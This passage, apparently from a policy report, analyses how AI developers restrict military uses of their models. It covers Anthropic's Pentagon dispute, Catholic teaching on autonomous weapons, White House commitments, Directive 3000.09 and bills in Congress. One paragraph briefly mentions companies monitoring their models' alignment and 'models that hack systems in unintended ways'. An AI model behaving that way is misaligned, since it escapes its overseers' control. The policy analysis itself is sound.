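That correction came too late for the prisoners whom interrogators had already abused, so the reply does not show that "lawful" is a sufficient safeguard. It does show that a company's own wording is no better if it is equally vague. It matters more whether a restriction describes an act or needs a legal opinion to interpret. An analyst can usually tell whether location records came from a data broker, so OpenAI's amended clause on purchased data is harder to reinterpret than a promise to obey surveillance law. When employees at AI companies asked Shoker whether the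 "lawful purposes" language was strong enough, she told them it depends, partly on whether they trust their leaders to respond when something goes wrong.

### Is it inconsistent to permit some lethal uses?

In *Selective Virtue* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the retired US Army officer Scott Rutter accepts that Anthropic's concerns about autonomous targeting and domestic spying are legitimate but denies that they form a coherent ethic. Anthropic had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for missile and cyber defence, and its technology supported a campaign that struck more than 1,700 targets in Iran in 72 hours. It objected only to the other two uses, a position Rutter calls "risk management dressed as moral philosophy". He adds that Amodei has predicted AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, yet his company keeps building it as fast as it can.

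The point about jobs proves little, because a company that harms workers may still be right about drones, though its record may be a reason to trust it less. Rutter also overstates how much choice Anthropic had in the Iran campaign, since the company had no control over Claude there. Amodei did later say, however, that the use was within Anthropic's policies.

It can be consistent to permit some killing and refuse other killing. As Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues explain, the just war tradition, which shaped the modern law of armed conflict, allows soldiers to deliberately attack enemy fighters but not civilians. It also rules out some methods altogether, such as biological weapons. On similar grounds, a developer can accept missile defence and reject weapons that choose their own targets.

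Rutter's charge is stronger against Anthropic's stated reason. If Claude is too unreliable to choose a target, it may also be too unreliable to summarise the file that leads an officer to choose one. Anthropic can answer that the officer will catch the mistake, but that is a fair answer only if the officer can check the summary against fresh imagery or another source. Whether Anthropic's position is consistent therefore depends on how people use the system, which Anthropic cannot observe.

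### Who gave developers the authority?

Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) argues that legislatures and international bodies should decide whether AI may kill without human oversight or watch a whole population. Companies and officials are settling these questions in contract talks instead. Nuclear technology, aviation and pathogen research all have binding international regimes, however imperfect, but AI has none. Shoker writes more bluntly that democracy cannot survive on the goodwill of chief executives who can afford to lose $200 million.

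Chatham House also gives the best answer, which is that suppliers routinely restrict the use of their technology, for example by country, industry or the user's age. A buyer who dislikes the terms can find another seller. On this view, Anthropic needed no public mandate because it was deciding only what it would sell.

This answer works while the buyer has real alternatives, but it does not explain who should make the rules for everyone. Rutter proposes a standing panel of technologists and ethicists from AI companies, military commanders, members of Congress, lawyers and civil liberties advocates. The panel would set binding standards on human control and on surveillance. He insists on rotating the industry members to stop companies from capturing the panel, which suggests that he sees the main danger. But unless Congress gave the panel authority, it would be as unelected as Amodei, and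 a government that dislikes its standards could abolish it almost as easily as Axon replaced its board.

### Can developers refuse more and decide less?

The first and fourth arguments seem to conflict. One is that developers should refuse more military work, and the other is that they lack the standing to decide such things. Dorsey and colleagues make both arguments. They write that companies should build limits into their products and that private firms cannot set the ethical thresholds alone.

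The two are compatible if refusing to take part differs from making rules for others. A developer that withholds its model from targeting leaves the Pentagon free to use another model and Congress free to permit or forbid the use of AI in targeting. Like an engineer who resigns over a contract, the developer claims authority only over its own work. Dorsey and colleagues accordingly treat company limits as an extra precaution that cannot replace the legal reviews states must carry out on new weapons. They also criticise Amodei for not using his statement to call for stricter international rules, which would have moved the decision to a more legitimate forum.

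Broad refusals also require less judgement from the company than narrow ones. If a company allows targeting only when an officer has ten minutes, a recent image and a second source, it is helping to write military procedure, which a simple ban on targeting avoids. Developers that want to refuse more uses without taking on more decisions should therefore prefer broad exclusions, and leave detailed conditions on review times and records to the military or to Congress. However, a broad exclusion also rules out uses that might protect civilians.

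The conflict becomes real when the buyer has no alternative, because a developer's refusal then in effect sets public policy. This can happen even in a competitive market if a company adds a refusal to a model an army already depends on, since the army cannot replace the model in the middle of an operation. The first argument may still be right about the ethics, but the fourth is strongest in this situation. To answer it, a developer would need to give early notice and, as Anthropic offered, help with the transition.

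### What ethicists can add

Lawyers can tell a developer what the law permits, and engineers can measure how often a model fails. A use can be legal and reliable and still be wrong to support, as Shereshevsky's case of lawful but unlimited targeting shows. Ethicists are trained to examine the reason behind a restriction. They can ask whether that reason is the company's real objection, and whether it also rules out something the contract allows.

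Ethicists can also ask who bears the harm. Axon's ethics board insisted that the company's ultimate customer should be the community, not the police, and Axon responded by setting up a group of community leaders to comment on its products. People living under military drones have no such group to speak for them in contract negotiations.

Without access to classified use, however, ethicists cannot tell which experiment a real targeting room most resembles. They would most need to know whether officers see the original documents or only a summary. An ethicist with a security clearance would learn some of this but might not be allowed to publish it. Yet much of the value of Axon's board came from its members' freedom to tell legislators and the public what the company was planning. An armed force could help outsiders without exposing any operation by publishing aggregate figures, starting with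 the share of machine-suggested targets that its officers reject.

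## Catholic and other religious scrutiny of developers

On 16 March 2026, a week after Anthropic sued the Pentagon, fourteen Catholic scholars filed an amicus brief supporting the company in the D.C. Circuit. Most of them teach theology or philosophy at Catholic universities. Their brief contains hardly any law and argues from Catholic moral teaching that Anthropic was right to refuse two uses of Claude. Two months later Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical, one of the most authoritative forms of papal teaching, which set a stricter standard than Anthropic's and called for AI to be "disarmed".

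### The scholars' brief

The Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) told the court that they did not speak for the Church. Four of them, including the philosopher Joseph Vukov, wrote the substance of the argument. Vukov serves on an AI research group for the Vatican's department for culture and education.

Their main objection to autonomous weapons comes from the just war tradition's rules on how to fight, known as *jus in bello*. Whoever uses force must judge whether it is proportionate to a legitimate military goal, and must not target noncombatants. The scholars regard applying these rules as a matter of prudential judgement, "not mere pattern matching", meaning that someone has to weigh the particular situation. On this view, the rules require a human judgement, so an attack without one breaks them by definition, however accurate the weapon is.

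The argument depends on what counts as a "particular" judgement, and the scholars do not say how close to the attack that judgement has to come. The argument is doubtful when a commander sends a Harpy drone to destroy any radar transmitting from an empty stretch of desert, because the commander has judged quite specifically what it may hit. It is powerful when the drone is sent into a town to find men with rifles, since the commander has judged nothing about the men it finds. The argument therefore does not show that every autonomous weapon is wrong by definition.

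The scholars also gave reasons that do not depend on Catholic teaching, though they consider these less authoritative. They argued that autonomous weapons obscure who is acting, move responsibility from people to machines, and speed up already fast military decisions, perhaps to the point where no person can take part.

Amodei's stated reason for the weapons restriction was that current models are too unreliable. The scholars sympathised, and contrasted Claude with self-driving cars, which Waymo expects to be at least ten times safer than human drivers. But they said they would oppose autonomous weapons "even if shown to be perfectly reliable". So Anthropic would lose their support if it decided that Claude was reliable enough to choose targets and dropped the restriction.

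The scholars first objected to mass surveillance on grounds of human dignity. In Catholic thought, people's dignity is bound up with their relationships, which private communication serves. The scholars argued that a government that collects private messages for its own ends treats people as objects and their relationships as sources of data. They accepted that privacy is not an absolute right, but thought mass surveillance by the military clearly violates it. They also appealed to subsidiarity, the principle that the smallest competent body, such as a family, town or state, should handle a decision. Mass surveillance, they argued, gives a remote central authority the power to judge people whose lives it knows little about.

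Amodei worried most that agencies can buy location and browsing records from data brokers. The argument about communication fits this worry poorly, because those records are not messages between friends. Subsidiarity fits it better, because the danger is how much one central authority can learn about everyone. Anthropic's restriction protects only Americans, but the dignity argument supports a much wider one, since an Iranian or a Palestinian has the same dignity as an American. The scholars applauded the company's stand without mentioning this difference.

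They described the two restrictions as "minimal standards of ethical conduct" and said they had no general partiality to Anthropic. Many of them hold different views about where AI development is heading. They did not assess the other military work that Anthropic permitted, including decision support. Their brief was about the two restrictions, so it did not need to cover that work, and the omission does not imply approval. But their reasoning also bears on decision support, even if they did not intend it to. If an officer approves a list of targets after spending a few seconds on each, it is hard to say that anyone has judged whether each attack is proportionate.

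The scholars also relied on Anthropic's account of itself when they wrote that the restrictions follow from "Constitutional AI", the company's method of training models on written principles. But that training may not extend to Anthropic's military models, and the usage policy on Claude Gov was only a contractual promise. The brief therefore overstates how deeply the restrictions were built into the model.

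The brief was not legally binding, and the court ruled against Anthropic in September. The scholars said that no one apart from them and their lawyers had written or paid for the brief, so there is no sign of a bargain. Still, Anthropic benefited more than the scholars did, because it gained moral support for restrictions it had already adopted and they asked it for nothing more.

### *Antiqua et nova*

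According to the scholars, the Vatican has spoken against autonomous weapons since at least 2013. *Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI that Pope Francis approved in January 2025, gives the reasons in paragraphs 99 to 103. The note says that autonomous weapons make war easier to wage, which weakens the principle that war must be a last resort in self-defence. They could also multiply beyond human oversight and start an arms race. Because they lack the human capacity for moral judgement, Francis wanted states to prohibit their use, beginning with a commitment to greater human control.

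Paragraph 103 covers military AI more broadly, calling for "the highest levels of ethical scrutiny" whenever anyone develops or deploys AI in armaments, though it does not forbid all military AI. This scrutiny would presumably apply to targeting software, even if an officer approves each strike.

Paragraph 111 of the note states that only a human being can be morally responsible, and quotes the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it "unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine". On this view, an officer who blames the software after a wrongful strike makes a moral mistake as well as a legal one, and so would a developer who blames the model's unpredictable behaviour.

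*Antiqua et nova* leaves open who should check that developers meet these standards. In paragraph 110 it calls on individuals, companies, governments and international organisations to "work at their proper levels" for the good of all. This again applies the principle of subsidiarity and would allow a good deal of self-regulation, which Leo was less willing to accept.

### What *Magnifica humanitas* adds

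Leo's encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), is dated 15 May 2026, and he presented it at the Vatican ten days later. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) describes its passages on weapons as building on the Church's long-held position. In paragraph 198, the central passage on weapons, Leo forbids leaving "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to machines. His reason, quoted by the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), is that moral judgement "cannot be reduced to calculation" because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person.

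This is close to the earlier note, except that the words "or otherwise irreversible" apply to more than weapons. In the same paragraph, Leo also criticises the effect of AI on war in general. He writes that AI can only make conflict faster and more impersonal, that it lowers the threshold for violence, and that it turns defence into "threat prediction", which reduces victims to data. These criticisms would apply to software that ranks targets for an officer to approve, which neither Anthropic's restrictions nor OpenAI's weapons clause covers.

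Paragraph 192 caused more argument. In it, Leo calls just war theory "now outdated" because people have too often used it to justify any kind of war, although he still accepts a right to self-defence "in the strictest sense". The Trump administration had recently invoked the theory, and Leo had clashed with the White House over the war in Iran, according to Agence France-Presse's *No AI algorithm can make war morally acceptable, says Pope Leo* (2026).

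Pope Leo's apparent rejection of just war theory does less damage than it seems to the court brief in which fourteen Catholic theologians relied on it. The theory has one set of rules for when a state may go to war and another for how it may fight. Leo's complaint about people who justify any war concerns the first set, while the theologians used the second. Their conclusion about machines and lethal decisions also appears in paragraph 198, where it does not depend on the theory.

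### What "disarming" AI means

The word "disarmed" comes from paragraph 110. According to Vatican News' *Pope Leo Issues 'Magnifica humanitas' Urging the Disarmament of AI* (2026), Leo said at the launch that he chose it after hearing "very troubling voices" about autonomous weapons and about algorithms that can deny people healthcare, employment or security on the basis of prejudiced data. He acknowledged that the word was forceful and recalled the Church's support for nuclear disarmament.

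Disarming AI therefore means taking away its power to make decisions that gravely harm people, whether the system is flying a drone or screening patients. The comparison with nuclear weapons conveys how serious Leo thinks the matter is, but it is inexact. Inspectors can count warheads, but the same AI model can draft both letters and target lists. A developer that wanted to obey paragraph 110 could not tell from the word "disarming" alone what to change.

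Leo was more specific on 30 October, when he addressed a meeting of AI researchers and other experts at the Vatican (Leo XIV 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, official Italian text). Citing paragraphs 198 to 200 of the encyclical, he said that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must remain under effective, informed and responsible human control. He warned that a person whose name goes onto a list of suspects or into a border database may be reduced to a piece of data.

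Leo's standard is demanding because it requires the human decision to be informed. Amodei defended Claude's use in Iran on the principle that a human makes the final decision. If the officer who approved the strike at Minab saw a file describing the school as a naval headquarters, a human made that decision, but it would not have met Leo's standard because the officer did not know what the building was. Leo's standard is better than a simple requirement for human approval because it covers the quality of the decision. Someone would still need to define how much an officer has to know, which is a matter for military procedure rather than an encyclical.

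He also rejected proposals to give AI systems legal personhood. He thought it would obscure human responsibility and leave victims facing "a faceless entity", in Silverman's translation (*Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, 2026). The argument extends Berdyaev's point from blame to compensation. A family whose child has died in a strike needs a person or an institution to answer for the death and compensate them, which software cannot do.

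### The duties of those who build AI

Leo, citing paragraphs 97 and 104, told the same meeting that the people who make AI have a responsibility to guide its applications, change them and, when necessary, refuse them. This gives religious backing to something that developers and individual engineers have done on their own. An engineer at Google who declined to work on a classified contract could cite his statement, although Google would not have to respect the refusal.

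He added that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. In sharp contrast, Hegseth put speed first in his January memorandum. Leo also criticised those who see AI development only as a race to win. Google's leaders cited global competition as a reason for dropping the company's weapons pledge, so this criticism applies to developers as much as to the Pentagon.

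The encyclical does not rely on developers to regulate themselves. PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* reports that it calls for robust regulation, tells developers to work for the common good instead of profit, and denounces a "culture of power" behind the AI race. Leo went further in October. The Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026) reports that he considered the ethical principles already known but thought the world lacked effective international institutions to put them into practice. In his view, these institutions need shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain remedies for harm.

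Every developer's limits on military use fall short of that list. Anthropic's restrictions were clear enough to fight over, but nobody outside the Pentagon could check whether it obeyed them. OpenAI's safeguards may let its staff stop a forbidden request, but the government has blacked out the section of the contract on oversight. Neither company's terms offer anything to a person harmed by a breach. Leo is right that another set of principles would not fix this, but he has not described in any detail the institution that would. An international body would have the same trouble seeing into classified networks as everyone else.

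### The appeal to states in Geneva

In the October speech, Leo also encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. The Geneva meeting was a review conference of the CCW, the UN convention under which states discuss such weapons.

The Holy See, the Church's central government, belongs to that convention in its own right, so it could present its views to the conference as a participant, whereas companies and campaigners have to persuade a government to act for them. It submitted a position paper, according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In the paper, it asks for a moratorium and a binding treaty, with a ban on autonomous weapons that choose people as targets, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026).

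That ban is easier to defend than the scholars' claim about every autonomous weapon. It covers the drone hunting for men with rifles, where the moral objection is strongest, but not a system that shoots down incoming missiles. A treaty would also bind a state that accepted it, whichever supplier the state used, whereas other suppliers took over Anthropic's work when the company refused the Pentagon's terms.

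### Disagreement among Catholics

Craig Albert, who directs graduate programmes in intelligence and security studies at Augusta University, is a Catholic convert who once considered the priesthood. In *A Catholic Security Scholar’s Case for Responsible Military AI*, Albert (2026) says he cannot treat an encyclical as just another opinion article, but he disagrees with Leo on two points.

The first is just war theory. As Albert describes it, the doctrine permits war only as legitimate defence against grave and certain aggression. A proper authority must wage it, after peaceful alternatives have failed, with serious prospects of success and without causing greater evils than it prevents. Albert accepts that the world has better tools for settling disputes than it used to, but he doubts that these have made the doctrine obsolete.

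Albert and Leo may differ little on this point. Albert reads Leo as declaring war itself morally unacceptable, but paragraph 192 expressly keeps the right to self-defence. A state exercising that right would still have to consider the questions in just war theory about whether its response was proportionate and had any chance of succeeding. Leo seems to object mainly that governments answer these questions dishonestly.

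They differ more over what to do about AI. Albert argues that democratic societies must be prepared to use it responsibly in war if they want to protect the dignity Leo is defending. He wants them to continue developing military AI, "but with much better, stronger guardrails". This is a serious argument, because a country under attack by AI-guided drones may need AI to shoot them down, and a moral rule that left its people defenceless would do little to protect their dignity.

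Guardrails could satisfy the part of paragraph 198 that forbids handing lethal decisions to machines, since a rule can keep a person in charge of each one. They would do less to address Leo's fear that AI makes wars easier to start and get used to. Even a perfectly supervised targeting system might make a war look quick and easy to the politicians considering it, though this is a prediction about how governments behave and it is too early to test. Leo's claim that AI can "only" make conflict faster and more impersonal is also too strong, because careful use of decision support can help officers keep track of where civilians are. Albert is more persuasive than Leo on defensive systems. On autonomous weapons that target people, he would need to show which guardrail could replace human judgement.

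### Should a church influence a country's defence?

Many Americans are not Catholic and have no reason to accept a rule about weapons because a pope teaches it. If the Pentagon chose its software on the authority of an encyclical, it would be imposing one religion's teaching on people who reject it. This objection resembles the one against Amodei, since the public elected neither him nor the pope.

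The Church is not claiming the power to decide, which would make the objection decisive. The scholars asked a court to consider an argument, and Pope Leo urged states to negotiate a treaty that their own governments would have to accept. Religious citizens may try to persuade a democracy like anyone else, and their arguments should be judged on whether they offer reasons that others can assess.

The scholars' case against autonomous weapons can also be made without religion. International humanitarian law contains the same duties to spare civilians and avoid disproportionate harm that the scholars took from the just war tradition, so a lawyer with no religion can ask whether a machine is able to carry them out. In August, the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC jointly called for a treaty on secular grounds. Silverman quotes their warning that the world is "dangerously close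 to crossing a moral red line". The scholars' case against surveillance depends more on specifically Catholic ideas such as subsidiarity, though someone unfamiliar with that idea could still object to concentrated power.

The White House is also badly placed to complain about religion in defence policy. Agence France-Presse reported that Leo's quarrel with it was partly over its own use of religion to justify conflict.

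### The Rome Call and other faiths

In February 2020 Microsoft and IBM signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics with the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body. The UN's food agency and an Italian government minister also signed. The document commits its signatories to six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. The technology company Cisco signed in 2024.

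The Rome Call has also become the main document through which different faiths have addressed AI companies together. Jewish and Muslim representatives signed it at the Vatican in January 2023. The then Archbishop of Canterbury, the Church of England's most senior cleric, signed in 2024. In July of that year, leaders from Buddhism and other Asian religions signed it in Hiroshima, chosen because of the 1945 atomic bombing.

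People who disagree about God, war and the state could agree on the Rome Call's six principles because they are general. None of them mentions weapons, so a developer can sign the document and still sell targeting software without plainly contradicting it. The document also does not provide for inspections or penalties.

Signing the Rome Call did little to restrain Microsoft. The company endorsed its privacy principle in 2020, and Microsoft engineers later helped Unit 8200 build the cloud storage that held Palestinians' phone calls. When Microsoft finally withdrew some services, it cited its own terms of service. The company had gained prestige by signing beside the Vatican and gave up very little in return. At most, the Rome Call gave critics a public promise to hold Microsoft to. The Catholic sisters who lead the latest shareholder proposal at Microsoft have a stronger tool, because the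 company has to put their proposal to a vote.

American evangelicals addressed military use more directly, in an article on war in *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. The Southern Baptist Convention's Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission published the statement in 2019. It accepts that AI may save lives and protect noncombatants, which puts it closer to Albert's position than to Leo's. But it requires human oversight or review of any lethal action that AI carries out or substantially enables, and it holds people fully morally responsible for what the system does. The word "enables" extends the requirement to decision support, which Anthropic's restrictions omit. The word "review" is weaker, since looking at a strike afterwards might satisfy it. The statement does not bind any developer, and its signatories were church leaders and scholars, not companies.

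The Quaker tradition has historically opposed all war, so removing autonomous weapons from a contract and leaving the rest would not meet its objection. The Quaker organisation AFSC therefore pays more attention to which companies supply armed forces at all, and publishes research that investors can use to avoid them. This can cost a developer money, but only if enough investors act on it. The Buddhist organisation Soka Gakkai International has joined Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. That campaign is directed at governments, so it changes nothing for developers until governments agree.

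### Developers at the Vatican

Technology executives had met with the Vatican before. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, met Pope Francis in February 2019, a year before the company signed the Rome Call. The timing was unusual in May 2026, when Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, joined Leo for the launch of the encyclical while the company was in court over its exclusion from Pentagon work. Olah asked for critics from outside the industry at the event, which Catholic News Service covered in *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*.

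Anthropic stood to gain a good deal from its co-founder's appearance with the Pope, because it markets itself as the ethical AI company and its own government had called it a threat to national security. It conceded little that anyone could enforce, since inviting criticism does not give critics access to its contracts or oblige it to respond.

The appearance carried some risk for Anthropic because the encyclical contradicts its position. Amodei does not object to autonomous weapons in principle, but paragraph 198 rules them out for reasons that better technology would not remove. If Anthropic ever supplies such a weapon, its critics can quote the encyclical that its co-founder helped launch.

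The danger for the Church in such events is that the audience will remember who was on the stage but not what the text said. The October meeting avoided some of this. The Pontifical Academy for Life held it with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, partly so that the Vatican's own AI commission could question experts in the field, the Associated Press reported. A commission of that kind could ask more of the next developer that wants to appear beside the Pope, starting with access to the company's military usage policy, including any exceptions it has granted, and permission to publish what the commission finds.

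## Proposals and rules in the United States

Pope Leo wants public institutions to hold AI developers to account. In the United States, the available instruments include promises that companies made at the White House, a directive that the Pentagon wrote for itself, and bills that would bind the Pentagon by law. The promises barely cover military use, and although the directive covers it, the Pentagon can rewrite that directive. Congress could set limits that neither the Pentagon nor a developer could drop alone, but most of what it has enacted so far only requires the Pentagon to test its systems and report on them.

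### Commitments to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test powerful generative models for dangers before release, to protect the models' weights from theft and to report on what the models could do. They did not promise to restrict any use by armed forces. The closest commitment was to report the uses for which a model was inappropriate, but it did not require companies to forbid those uses.

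Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the companies had kept their commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the original text, and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point only if documents it had published itself by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

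The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This has some military relevance, because anyone who steals a model can run it without the developer's policies or monitoring. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Companies have good reason to keep their security measures private, and seven of the eight commitments did not require them to publish anything. Palantir was among the 11 companies that scored zero, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this commitment is a poor fit for companies that largely do not develop models.

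The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders could not check the promises than that companies broke them. The White House had not set up a way to monitor compliance. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should report what they have done to fulfil a commitment, perhaps six months after making it.

The Trump administration also chose voluntary promises. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after meeting with the president, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The commitment has four points. Companies are to run internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) during training and deployment. These controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats,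 and models that hack systems in unintended ways, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*. An internal team is to check that the controls work. The other two points cover assessment by third parties and an independent board-level committee that reviews reports on the company's progress.

None of the points, as reported, mentions military customers, targeting or surveillance. Taken literally, a promise to monitor models during deployment would cover classified networks, where Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. Nothing reported about the document suggests that the companies or the president, who also signed it, meant it to cover those networks.

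Trump described the commitment as "morally binding". The White House announced no means of enforcement, so a company that breaks it risks embarrassment but faces no penalty under the document itself. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the commitment "a start". Amodei signed it days after the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work, and said ways to address AI's risks were "still under discussion".

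### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012, and its current version from January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon.

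The directive does not require a person to control the weapon by hand or approve each attack. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, cited in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. For example, a commander might study a stretch of coast, conclude that any missile launcher there belongs to the enemy, and send a drone to find and destroy launchers on its own. The commander has exercised judgement before the drone has found anything, and the Pentagon's reviewers must decide whether that is enough.

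Senior officials normally review such a weapon twice. Before formal development begins, it needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the military fields it, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The weapon must work in realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. It must also stay within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop and request input from an operator.

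The directive allows weapons that pass both reviews, so it is closer to a licensing procedure than a ban. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The 2023 revision lengthened the document from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart of the decisions officials must work through. Experts told Breaking Defense that these additions would help people developing robotic weapons.

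The Pentagon can also change the directive itself. CSIS reports that on 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year after that. The deadline was 3 September. Just Security described the update as still pending in July, and no new version appears to have been published since.

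A week after the memorandum, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth, warning that a hurried rewrite could endanger American troops and their allies. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that officials were hurrying to meet the deadline. Annual revision is a reasonable way to keep up with the technology, but it would let the officials who want weapons quickly decide each year how much scrutiny those weapons need.

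The rewrite also matters for developers' contracts. A looser directive would probably loosen OpenAI's weapons clause too, without any negotiation with OpenAI.

### What Congress has already enacted

Congress has mostly imposed reporting requirements, through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that it treats as one of the few it must pass each year. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The 2025 act requires yearly reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. The 2026 act also requires written notice of any waiver within 30 days of the decision, including the reason for it and its expected length.

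These duties make breaches and exceptions easier to see but do not prevent them. The military could use an unreviewed weapon in combat for a month before the committees heard of it. Much of the detail may also be in a classified annex that members cannot discuss in public.

The 2026 act also orders a Pentagon team to write a standard framework by June 2027 for assessing AI models in general, including their compliance with ethical principles, and to assess the major systems by January 2028. Congress set no minimum standard of performance. It defined a major system as one with at least 500 users a year, and Basumallik and colleagues worry that some of the most powerful systems might be available to only a few people. Software used only by a targeting cell of twenty, for example, could fall well below the threshold.

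### Senator Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act

Democratic senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate on 17 March, two weeks after the formal designation of Anthropic. The bill went to the Armed Services Committee, on which she sits. It encourages the armed forces to adopt AI "aggressively" but forbids three uses.

The bill's simplest prohibition bars the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Another bars it from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis", wherever the data came from. This covers the purchased location and browsing records that worried Amodei. It seems stricter than OpenAI's amended contract, which forbids only "intentional" surveillance. An analyst who searched a million people's phone records for a foreign agent's contacts would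 need a legal basis for searching each person's records. This prohibition protects foreigners in the United States but not Americans abroad.

The prohibition on weapons is less strict than its publicity implies. Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026) announced a ban on firing autonomous weapons to kill "without human authorization", but the bill's text forbids them from using lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". Most of that phrase comes from the directive, and the bill does not define it. The word "supervision" suggests an added requirement that a person keep watching after launch. The bill also ties other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to the directive "dated January 25, 2023", so the Pentagon could not lower that standard by rewriting the directive later.

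The defense secretary could waive the weapons prohibition for a particular system for up to a year at a time, but could not delegate the decision. The secretary would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances required the waiver and that the system was no more likely to depart from the commander's intent than trained people doing the same job. Congress would have to be notified of the waiver within five days.

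This waiver matches Amodei's public reasoning almost exactly, because it treats unreliability as the main problem and allows the weapon once it performs as well as a person. The Catholic scholars would still object, because they oppose autonomous weapons however reliable they are. The waiver would also be hard to apply honestly, since it requires a documented human error rate "under equivalent conditions", which may not exist for many battlefield tasks. A weapon that precisely carried out a commander's mistaken intent would still qualify for the waiver.

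The bill does not cover decision-support software unless it is part of an autonomous weapon or tracks people in the United States. An officer who took only seconds to approve a machine's list of foreign targets would not violate the bill.

### The 2027 defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June. Slotkin had told NOTUS, in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*, that she expected her bill to go into the starting text, which would show agreement between the parties. The draft addresses her three subjects, but its language largely follows a bill by two other Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The committee's Republican majority accepted that language.

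The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, Coons and Reed's bill in the U.S. Senate, would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, with rigorous human oversight. It would write a version of the directive's reviews into law and make each approval last three years. It also appears to define "appropriate levels of human judgment", but its two levels describe how dangerous a weapon's failure would be, without specifying how much judgement an operator should exercise. Level 1 covers weapons that pose little or no risk to life if they fail, and Level 2 covers those that pose a moderate or high risk.

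AI software that is not a weapon has two separate risk levels. It is placed in the higher one if it uses certain private data, or if its failure would severely affect the military's ability to carry out the mission. Harm to civilians is not a criterion, so a program that wrongly put a school on a target list might be rated low risk if the rest of the mission could go ahead. The exceptions also include autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which could exempt targeting software from review altogether.

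The surveillance clause has a larger loophole. It forbids tracking people in the United States without a warrant, "except for activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". Buying people's data is already lawful, so this exception would allow the practice Amodei most wanted to stop.

Another exception covers weapons that no human continuously monitors. The defense secretary could exempt such a weapon from the review rules after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, unless one of the congressional defense committees objected within 30 days. Courts might not uphold this committee veto, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overrule an executive decision without passing a law. The reviewing official under the bill would be Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

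The committee's draft would impose firmer duties than the Coons-Reed bill alone. Liang reports that it would require systems to let people intervene and take manual control, and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These records and the repository come close to the logs and incident reports that could have shown what AI contributed at Minab. Testing would be the job of an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

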